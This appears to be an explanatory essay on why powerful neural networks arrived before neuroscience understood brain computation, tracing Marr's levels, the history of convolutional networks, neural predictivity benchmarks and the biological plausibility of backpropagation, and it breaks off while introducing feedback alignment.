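# Why powerful learning systems arrived before anyone understood how brains compute

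## What it means to understand a system that computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, and it learns a task from data. Such programs recognise faces, translate between languages, write software and prove theorems. Their inventors took the first idea from the brain, whose nerve cells also form networks and change with experience. But engineers did not need to understand how brains work to build machines with comparable abilities. Neuroscientists still cannot say how a brain turns the activity of its cells into a recognised face or a chosen word, and nobody can fully explain how the machines work either.

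### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives them from other neurons at contact points called synapses, where a pulse in one cell usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire its own pulse. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength, which is a large part of how animals learn. According to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (2024), a human brain has around 86 billion neurons, each with inputs from about 10,000 others on average. That makes roughly a million billion (10^15) synapses. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) puts the number of neuron types in the hundreds.

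An artificial unit keeps very little of this. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number that sets how readily the unit responds. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With weights 2 and −1, b at zero, and inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 2 and so is the output. If the first input is 1 instead, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. A unit does nothing else, so if two networks have the same arrangement of units but one sorts photographs and the other judges board positions, the difference lies entirely in their weights.

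Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, the program measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with many more examples. A language model's examples come from ordinary text, split into words and fragments called tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

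After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with living things, which learn on every timescale, from the seconds it takes to get used to a noise to the millennia of evolution.

### Three questions about a cash register

A shopper can predict every total a cash register will print without knowing what is inside it. David Marr, a vision scientist, used the cash register in his book *Vision* (1982) to separate three questions about any machine that processes information. These are now known as Marr's levels of analysis.

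At the computational level, we explain what a cash register does and why. It adds prices because ordinary expectations about shopping require addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the cashier takes the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, and they do not depend on how the machine is built.

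The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them. It might hold decimal digits and add from the right, carrying whenever a column passes nine, or it might work in binary. Decimal notation makes it easy to spot a power of ten and hard to spot a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the transistors in the till. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

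An answer at one level leaves many possible answers at the others, so it is hard to work out the rest from the hardware. Marr advised extreme caution about inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons before knowing what the neurons have to compute. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio had themselves published an algorithm for seeing depth with two eyes. Experiments on human perception later persuaded them that the brain does not use it, though their account of the problem did not have to change.

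Large language models do things that nobody can predict from the objective, the data and the architecture, even though people seem at first to understand them at all three levels. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware, the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and the designers chose the objective. Most of the missing understanding is at the algorithmic level. The same sequence of multiplications runs whether the model is adding two numbers or finishing a sonnet, so listing them doesn't explain how it does either. The computational level is also somewhat uncertain, because "predict the next token" describes the problem the network was trained on, and the trained network may solve quite different ones along the way.

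### Four tests of understanding

Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. So researchers look for an ability that a person with real understanding should have, and they have at least four candidates.

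Prediction is the easiest test of understanding to check, and also the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory of their motion. It also describes neural networks that learned to predict simulated orbits well but failed on related physics tasks, although Newton's laws had generated all the data. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts new participants' choices better than classical theories do. But critics found that in some cases it does well even without the task information, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. Such models can still be useful, for instance in adjusting a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. Neuroscientists are split on whether they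 will help anyone understand brains, according to *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

Being able to repair a system is a harder test of understanding. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed this test in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the example in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist takes a hundred radios, cuts one transistor out of each and listens. If the radios buzz and the effect is statistically significant, the biologist concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound, which is true but doesn't help much with the repair. However, a technician who swaps boards until the radio works may learn almost nothing about how it works.

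Jonas and Kording describe a test in which someone understands a brain region if they can specify its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them exactly enough for a synthetic part to replace it. Some neuroengineers are attempting this for sensory and memory systems. But the synthetic part could be a neural network fitted to recordings, in which case the engineer would have a working prosthesis without being able to explain how the region computes.

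The last of the four standards is being able to rebuild the system from the explanation alone. Lazebnik's engineer meets it, because the circuit diagram is enough to reproduce what the radio does. For neural networks, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, imagine an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a powerful image classifier directly, without training. Nobody had such a language when they wrote. Copying the weights would not count, because a copy of a system doesn't explain it. The standard may be too strict for general use, since meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well and nobody can build one, but it is the hardest of the four to meet by accident.

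### The recipe and the trained network

Building a neural network doesn't by itself pass the rebuilding test, because engineers write only the training recipe. The recipe consists of the architecture, which lays out the units and their connections; the objective, which defines the error; and the learning rule, which changes the weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the recipe for a network that recognises objects fits in under 100 lines of code, and that students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and current language models have billions, none of them chosen by a person. Researchers can inspect every weight, but in 2019 Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they grasped how an object-recognition network tells a cat from a dog.

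Researchers can improve a system's capability, measured by its performance on tasks, knowing only how to train it. They can change the learning rule or the data, see within days whether the error falls further, and keep what works. At the time of the paper, practitioners mostly looked inside a network to check whether learning had stalled. The methods for studying what a network had learned revealed too little to help anyone improve it.

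Even people who know every line of a network's training code can be surprised by how the network learns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before leaving on holiday and so discovered an effect no one had expected. In this effect, called "grokking", a network that has long seemed only to memorise its examples abruptly starts to get new ones right.

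Lillicrap and Kording apply the same distinction to brains. The recipe would be the genome, the way a brain develops, and the rules by which synapses change, and the counterpart of the trained network is an adult's particular set of synaptic strengths. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, or roughly one for every 170,000 of the brain's 10^15 synapses, so genes cannot specify the connections one at a time. They advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work before asking how it works, partly because they suspect that the learned part cannot be compressed into anything a person could hold in mind. This is a conjecture by analogy, and the analogy is incomplete because neuroscientists have yet to find most of the brain's recipe, whereas engineers wrote the one for their networks.

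### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

In his short book *Vehicles* (1984), the brain anatomist Valentino Braitenberg described the imbalance between making a machine and explaining it. One of his imaginary machines is a cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor run faster. A lamp on the right therefore drives the right wheel faster than the left, and the cart turns away from the lamp. Braitenberg calls this cart a coward. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it, and he calls it aggressive. If the wires are uncrossed again but light slows the motors, the cart steers to the lamp and stops facing it, which he calls love.

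Anyone can design these carts in an afternoon, but working out their wiring from the outside is harder, even when there are only two wires. A cart will turn away from lamps if it has straight wires that speed up its motors or crossed wires that slow them down. To tell which it has, an observer must think to check whether the cart speeds up or slows down near the light. Braitenberg called this difference in difficulty the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) quotes his explanation that deduction follows a straight path while induction has to search for one.

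Strictly, Braitenberg's law covers only attempts to infer a machine's internal workings from its behaviour. Neuroscientists have electrodes and microscopes, and AI researchers can read every weight in their models, so neither group has to rely on behaviour alone. But access may not be enough. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip in which they could observe every transistor, and did not recover how it processes information. Training also makes invention easier than Braitenberg described, because he at least decided where his wires went, whereas training sets a network's weights automatically.

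His law also has a hopeful corollary. "When we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity", he wrote. If that holds for brains or trained networks, they may be simpler than they look. Lillicrap and Kording expect the opposite for any system that has learned from a complicated world.

### Two fields in late 2026

Keller and Eisenmann relate how language models exhausted one language benchmark after another faster than the benchmarks' creators had expected, then in 2025 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Learning systems have since proved new theorems, and they write most of the code at leading AI laboratories. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) writes that neuroscientists now have better atlases, tools and models of the brain because they could draw on advances in AI, but that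 their methods of analysis have changed little over the past decade, "with one conspicuous exception". The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) reports that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and raises the possibility that the field needs a new concept of understanding. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) repeats an older description of neuroscience as theory-poor but model-rich. There are good models of some simple functions, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. For the cortex, Serre and Pavlick write that even a network that accurately predicts the responses of mouse neurons, and partly recovers their types and connections, does not reveal the circuit mechanisms by which the cortex computes. Some researchers doubt that "computes" is the right word. In The Transmitter's *Brains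 aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute cognition at all. If they do not, Marr's levels may be the wrong framework for studying them.

AI capability advanced faster than the understanding of brains, and it could also keep advancing faster than interpretability, the research into what goes on inside trained networks. History supports this prediction only if the same causes are still at work. Nobody needed a theory of the cortex to sell an image classifier, but people who give important work to a trained network have reasons to want to know what it is doing.

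The answer also depends on whether artificial networks are easier to understand than brains. Researchers can measure, copy and alter every part of a network and replay its training, which no one can do with a brain. Even so, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the effort to find the mechanisms inside networks as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework. Lillicrap and Kording had no doubt that full access makes an image network far easier to understand than a human brain, but they allowed that real brains might have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than networks.

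## Vision networks: one idea from the visual cortex, then decades of engineering

Engineers took one very useful idea about vision from the brain, which is to look for the same small features all over an image and then ignore their exact positions. The idea came from experiments on cats around 1960 and built on older ideas about neurons, but most of what made it work on photographs half a century later came from outside biology.

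### The perceptron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modeled the neuron as a switch, combining a threshold from physiology with logic from mathematics. Their unit fires only when the excitation reaching it passes the threshold. A unit with inputs A and B computes "A and B" if both must be active to pass the threshold, and "A or B" if one is enough. They showed that networks of such units can express logical propositions, as Kuzovkin (2020) recounts in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. The units did not learn, so a designer had to choose every connection.

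Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, gave the units adjustable weights. Rosenblatt (1958) found symbolic logic a poor tool for analysing systems whose "precise structure is unknown", and instead studied the statistics of networks with many random connections. He had started from the psychologist Karl Lashley's finding that damage to almost any part of a rat's cortex weakened a learned habit without erasing it, as if the memory were spread over the whole cortex.

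Rosenblatt called his networks perceptrons and built one as a machine. Its weights were adjustable resistors, which motors turned a little at a time as the machine learned from labelled examples (Sejnowski, 2020, *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*). Rosenblatt also proved that if some setting of the weights sorts the examples correctly, this procedure will find such a setting.

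An Oklahoma newspaper announced the project under the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blamed such coverage for part of the hostility towards his work, but thought the main cause might be that people misunderstood what he was trying to do. "A perceptron is first and foremost a brain model", he wrote, and inventors of pattern-recognition machines were welcome to use whatever they found helpful in it.

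Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that a simple perceptron can only separate categories that a single weighted sum can separate. It cannot, for example, learn to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a way to train them, and many researchers treated the question as settled. Most AI researchers turned to hand-written programs. Sejnowski once asked Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, why the field's pioneers had ignored brains. Newell replied that he had been open to ideas from brain research, but that too little was known at the time to help much.

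### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. At first the cells did not respond to the spots of light that readily excite neurons in the eye. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958 they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the slide.

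*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) described 303 cells and classed 233 of them as simple. Light in one strip of a simple cell's visual field excites it, and light in the strip alongside inhibits it. The cell therefore responds best to a bar or an edge at a specific position and angle. Turning a bar more than 5 to 10 degrees from that angle usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

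Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. These cells also responded best to a particular angle, but position mattered much less. One responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a region three degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the region would excite at least one of the simple cells, which would excite the complex cell. They had not traced these connections, and they called the scheme "obviously tentative". They also speculated that another step of the same kind could produce a cell that recognises a whole shape wherever it appears.

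### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned that speculation into a working program. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he thought it almost impossible to discover through physiological experiments alone how the brain recognises patterns, and hoped that a network with the same ability would give a powerful clue to how the brain does it. His network alternates layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. An S-cell responds to a feature at one place, and a C-cell responds if any S-cell for that feature in a small neighbourhood does. The next pair of layers does the same with combinations of features, so cells further along respond to larger patterns and tolerate larger shifts in position.

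For this to work, the network needs detectors for the same feature at every position. Fukushima arranged S-cells in sheets and gave every cell in a sheet identical input weights. When the most active cell in a sheet strengthened its connections, the program made the same change to all the others. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses behave this way, or how they could. He also knew that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy was not entirely correct, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station between the eye and the cortex, bypassing simple cells. He kept the hierarchy as an approximation of the main flow of information.

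Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each and without labels. After training, a different cell in the last layer responded to each digit, even when he moved, distorted or partly erased the digit. With all ten digits, the network worked only when he tuned its settings carefully. He thought more sheets of cells would solve that, but his computer had too little memory to test this.

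### Convolution and pooling

Engineers now call the S-cell step convolution and the C-cell step pooling, and both are simple enough to do by hand. Take a row of four pixels, 0 0 1 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, and a filter with the two weights (−1, 1). Lay the filter over the first two pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight above it and add the results. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat:

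- pixels 0 and 0: (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0
- pixels 0 and 1: (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1
- pixels 1 and 1: (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0

The output is 0 1 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 and the output becomes 0 0 1. Pooling replaces the outputs with a single number, often their maximum, which is 1 in both cases. The pooled unit therefore responds to the edge in either position, much as a complex cell does. An evenly lit row gives 0 0 0, so its maximum is 0. The reverse edge, 1 1 0 0, gives 0 −1 0, whose maximum is also 0, so a network needs a second filter to detect light-to-dark edges.

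In a real network, each layer has many filters, which are small squares of weights, and each filter produces a map of where its feature appears. Pooling usually covers only a few neighbouring positions at a time, because a network that discarded all information about position at once could not distinguish a face from a jumble of eyes and mouths.

Sharing weights also makes learning easier. If each of the three outputs in the example had its own weight for each of the four pixels, the network would have to learn 12 weights instead of 2 and learn about edges separately at every position. This is a good reason to use convolution whether or not the cortex does anything similar.

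### From zip codes to ImageNet

LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories used convolution for that reason. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) describes a network they trained to read digits from zip codes on American mail. Its error rate was 1% when it was allowed to reject about 9% of the digits. In the group's earlier work, the weights in the first few layers were chosen by hand, but LeCun explained that this network learned all its weights through backpropagation. A companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), presents the network's restricted structure as knowledge about the task that helps it generalise to new digits, whereas Fukushima had based much the same structure on the cat's visual cortex.

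The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Deep Neural Nets* that the companion paper still reads as remarkably modern, apart from its tiny scale of 7,291 training images and about 1,000 units. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet at a much larger scale and entered it in a yearly competition to classify photographs from the ImageNet database into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's first five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

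Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the system in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, more than 160 times as many images as the zip code network. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards built for video games, each with three gigabytes of memory. The winning figure came from averaging the answers of seven such networks. A single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

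AlexNet inherited the brain-inspired techniques of convolution and pooling from earlier networks, and it borrowed one new idea from the brain. Active neurons often suppress their neighbours, and the Toronto group added a step in which units do something similar. This lowered the error rate by a little over one percentage point. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that the step did not improve their own, deeper networks, and left it out. AlexNet's other improvements, such as units that trained faster and mirrored copies of the photographs as extra data, came from engineering.

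People disagree about how much credit biology deserves. Sejnowski rejects the old argument that aircraft designers need not study feathers, pointing out that the Wright brothers learned about wings by closely watching gliding birds. Fukushima drew on Hubel and Wiesel's work in a similar way. But Hubel and Wiesel's idea was available in 1962 and in a working program by 1980, and it took large labelled datasets and fast hardware to turn it into something people wanted to use. Some later designs build in much less of the convolutional structure derived from that idea. Vision transformers, for example, cut an image into patches and learn how to combine them, and they can match convolutional networks when they have enough data.

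### Predicting a monkey's neurons

After AlexNet, neuroscientists began to borrow from engineers. They had good models of the primary visual cortex (V1), which Hubel and Wiesel had studied. Their models were much poorer for V4, midway along the pathway for recognising objects, and for the inferotemporal cortex (IT) at its end, where neurons respond to complex things such as faces. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tried to model V4 and IT with networks selected only for how well they recognised objects.

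Researchers showed 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds to two macaque monkeys and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They then gave the same images to thousands of small convolutional networks. A computer search varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers, and drew the filter weights at random. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neural responses better. Among networks optimised for recognition, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.78. The best of these predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for that purpose.

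The standard measure of a network's "predictivity" takes four steps:

1. For each recording site, a program looks for a weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the site's responses to some of the images.
2. It uses the same weighted sum to predict the site's responses to images it has not yet used.
3. It squares the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which gives the share of the variation that the prediction captures.
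4. It corrects for noise, since a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image and no model can predict that part.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6, so its square is 0.36, and 72% of the site's variation repeats from one showing to the next. The network then explains 0.36 / 0.72, or half, of the variation that any model could explain. The score for a brain area is the median over its sites.

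Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, chosen for its performance on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below explained 51.7% in V4. They also tested whether the network predicted IT well merely because both distinguish object categories, such as faces and cars. A hypothetical model given the category of every image predicted IT much less well than the network did, and predicted almost nothing in V4.

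From this they drew an explanation at Marr's computational level, without trying to describe what each neuron detects. They argued that neurons in IT respond as they do because evolution and development selected for recognising objects, and that V4 is as it is because it has to supply IT. Neuroscience had also contributed to the network's match with the brain. In Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle*, Daniel Bear, a member of Yamins's group, called the correspondence "not entirely a coincidence, because one directly inspired the other".

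### More accurate networks, worse models

If recognising objects makes a network resemble IT, networks that recognise objects better should resemble IT more, and for several years they did. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score, a public ranking that anyone can submit a network to. It scores each network on how well it matches behaviour and recordings from several areas of monkey visual cortex, generally using the network's best-fitting layer for each area.

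The trend then reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had become worse at predicting IT responses in three of Brain-Score's datasets. They found the same with 135 networks and new recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had looked at many different points in each picture, so the recordings show which parts of a picture drive the neurons. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that usually go with faces, whereas the units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background. The evidence from these recordings is narrow, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the neurons came from regions known to respond to faces.

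Linsley and colleagues partly repaired the mismatch using data from an online game in which people had marked the parts of photographs they thought mattered for recognising the object. They trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on other parts, and these networks predicted IT better than any of the 135. Their architectures were ordinary, so the training probably mattered more.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks. In Brain-Score's data, the fit to IT rises with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explain roughly half of the variance, and falls among more accurate networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, fits IT no better than a small network from 2019.

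These comparisons use networks that other people trained, in many different ways and on different data, so it is hard to tell what causes the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They found a plateau. Their scores run up to 1, the best that noise in the data allows, and the curves they fitted show how slowly more computation helps the match to neurons:

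| Arithmetic operations in training | Match to neurons | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Behaviour here means how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. As networks grow, their mistakes become more like those of primates, but their internal activity hardly does. The last row is an extrapolation, and the behaviour curve climbs so slowly that a score of 0.9 would take around 10^32 operations.

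The plateau is better established than the decline because it appears in networks that differ only in ways the researchers chose. Either result contradicts the hope that progress in AI would automatically give neuroscience better models of the visual cortex.

### From predicting to explaining

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argued that a network can predict half of what a neuron does without explaining even that half. Photographs differ from one another in many ways at once. If every elephant shape comes with elephant skin, a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a neuron that relies on shape. To find out whether shape or texture matters, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of cats with the skin texture of elephants, people saw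 cats, but standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". Bowers and colleagues reviewed many such findings from psychology and concluded that the networks account for almost none of them.

James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others from the Brain-Score community replied in *Let's move forward* (2023) that the critics had no rival model that could take in any image and predict a response. They proposed adding more comparisons with human vision to Brain-Score, so that every model would be tested on them. Tal Golan and colleagues gave a different answer in the title of their reply, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023). In their view, the elephant-skinned cats are evidence against networks trained in one way on one set of photographs, and researchers can train others.

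That answer defends the method but weakens the evidence from its successes. If networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, a high score supports one hypothesis only if the others score lower, and often they don't. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested the best-known parallel between networks and the visual cortex, that early layers best predict V1 and later ones V4 and IT, by training networks directly on human brain scans instead of on a task. A network with a separate branch for each visual area predicted the scans accurately without developing such a hierarchy, so accurate prediction doesn't require one. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* found that networks trained only on brain scans rival the best task-trained networks at predicting areas that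 respond to faces, bodies and words, so good prediction doesn't show that object recognition shaped these areas.

Some of the match between networks and the brain comes without any learning. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ordinary convolutional networks score high on neural alignment even with random weights. The fitting step also raises the match, because it can draw on more than a thousand units for each neuron, as in the 2014 study. A network may contain the information a neuron carries along with a great deal that the brain does not use.

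Newer tests are designed to detect this. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) measures both how well a network's units predict neurons and how well the neurons predict the units. A network with many units that the neurons cannot predict could score well in the first direction but would score badly in the second. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses comparisons between real brains as its standard. A model of V4 should resemble a brain's V1 and IT as much as another brain's V4 does, but current models do not reproduce this pattern across regions.

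The defenders' best evidence comes from predictions that go beyond responses to more photographs. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) report in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* that optimising a network for a task predicts how IT changes when monkeys learn to recognise new objects. We would have no particular reason to expect this from a model that had only captured correlations in a fixed set of recordings. The result supports the idea that recognition shapes IT, but it doesn't show how the neurons recognise objects.

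Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) argue in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that to explain the brain with a model, researchers have to match parts of the model to parts of the brain. They also have to work out what those parts of the model do. Researchers have done both for the retina. Linsley and colleagues describe networks that learned to predict recordings from the salamander retina. Researchers then probed the networks' units to explain how retinal cells anticipate the path of a moving object. The retina is much simpler than the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and the networks that predict its activity are small. The best models of IT are large image classifiers, and researchers have so far worked out only parts of those, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a 2014 network.

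## Learning rules: backpropagation, dopamine and the brain

Convolution was inspired by the cat's visual cortex, but backpropagation, the method that set the networks' weights, came from calculus. Neuroscientists still do not know whether brains do anything like backpropagation.

### A chain of two weights

The smallest network that needs backpropagation is a chain with one input, one middle unit and one output, with a weight on each of the two links. To keep the arithmetic short, the middle and output units here each multiply what they receive by the weight on the incoming link. With an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 2, the middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the correct output was 0, the error is 1. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this example is half the squared error, or 0.5.

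To improve a weight we need its gradient, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weight rises. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards:

1. If the output rises slightly, the loss rises by that amount times the error, which is 1.
2. If the second weight rises slightly, the output rises by that amount times the middle unit's activity. The second weight's gradient is therefore error × activity = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
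3. If the first weight rises slightly, the middle unit's activity rises by that amount times the input, and the second weight then doubles the effect on its way to the output. The first weight's gradient is therefore error × second weight × input = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of each gradient from the matching weight. The first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the second from 2 to 1.95. The output becomes 0.3 × 1.95 = 0.585, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.17.

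Backpropagation gets all the gradients from one run forwards and one pass backwards, because each layer's calculation reuses the error signal already worked out for the layer after it. The gradients could also be found by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, but AlexNet has 60 million weights, so a single training step would take 60 million runs.

### From control theory to neural networks

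Engineers were doing calculations of this kind long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the use of gradients in systems with many stages to work by Kelley in 1960 and Bryson in 1961. Both worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering a process towards a goal. If a rocket ends up off target, an engineer wants to know how much each earlier adjustment contributed, and can work that out backwards from the end of the flight. A method for this was well known to control theorists in the 1950s, and a slight generalisation of it would have given them backpropagation, according to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*.

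The researchers who developed backpropagation did not discover it by studying synapses. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in a master's thesis in 1970, but wrote it in Finnish and never published it. *backstory of backpropagation* gives Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", since neural network researchers did not get the idea from the thesis. Paul Werbos claims that he developed the algorithm in 1971 and was frustrated in every attempt to publish it until around 1982. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous and gave researchers a practical way to train networks with middle layers, which Minsky and Papert had doubted anyone would find.

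### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes him and describes an outcry among neuroscientists at the time.

The chain of two weights shows what bothered them. To change the first weight, the program multiplied the error by the second weight, which was 2. In a brain, the first weight would be a synapse onto the middle neuron. The second would be a synapse onto another cell, at the far end of the middle neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its output. No obvious mechanism carries information about the strength of that distant synapse back to the middle neuron. Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of neural networks, named this the weight transport problem.

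Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, would need information to travel rapidly back along the axon. Axons carry substances back towards the cell body, but orders of magnitude more slowly than they carry signals forwards (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016, *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*). A separate set of neurons could carry the errors back, but then every synapse on the return path would have to match the strength of a synapse on the forward path, even as both changed.

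Timing is another difficulty. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, lists several ways in which backpropagation depends on a computer's memory and scheduling. No weight in the chain can change until the signal has gone all the way forward and the error has started back. Meanwhile, something has to store the middle unit's activity of 0.5, because the second weight's gradient depends on it. When a network's activity feeds back into itself over time, the program has to record that activity at every time step.

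Neuroscientists had simpler rules that avoid all this, but large networks learn poorly with them. The psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 rule, often paraphrased as "neurons that fire together, wire together", uses only the activity of the two cells at a synapse, so it cannot directly correct a mistake further on in the network. A brain could also broadcast one number to all its neurons, high after success and low after failure. Each neuron's small contribution would then have to be separated from the effects of all the others, which Lillicrap and colleagues explain gets harder as the network grows. Working out how much each synapse contributed to a success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by giving every unit its own error signal.

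### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward signal does not have to be accurate. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces each transported weight with a fixed random number.

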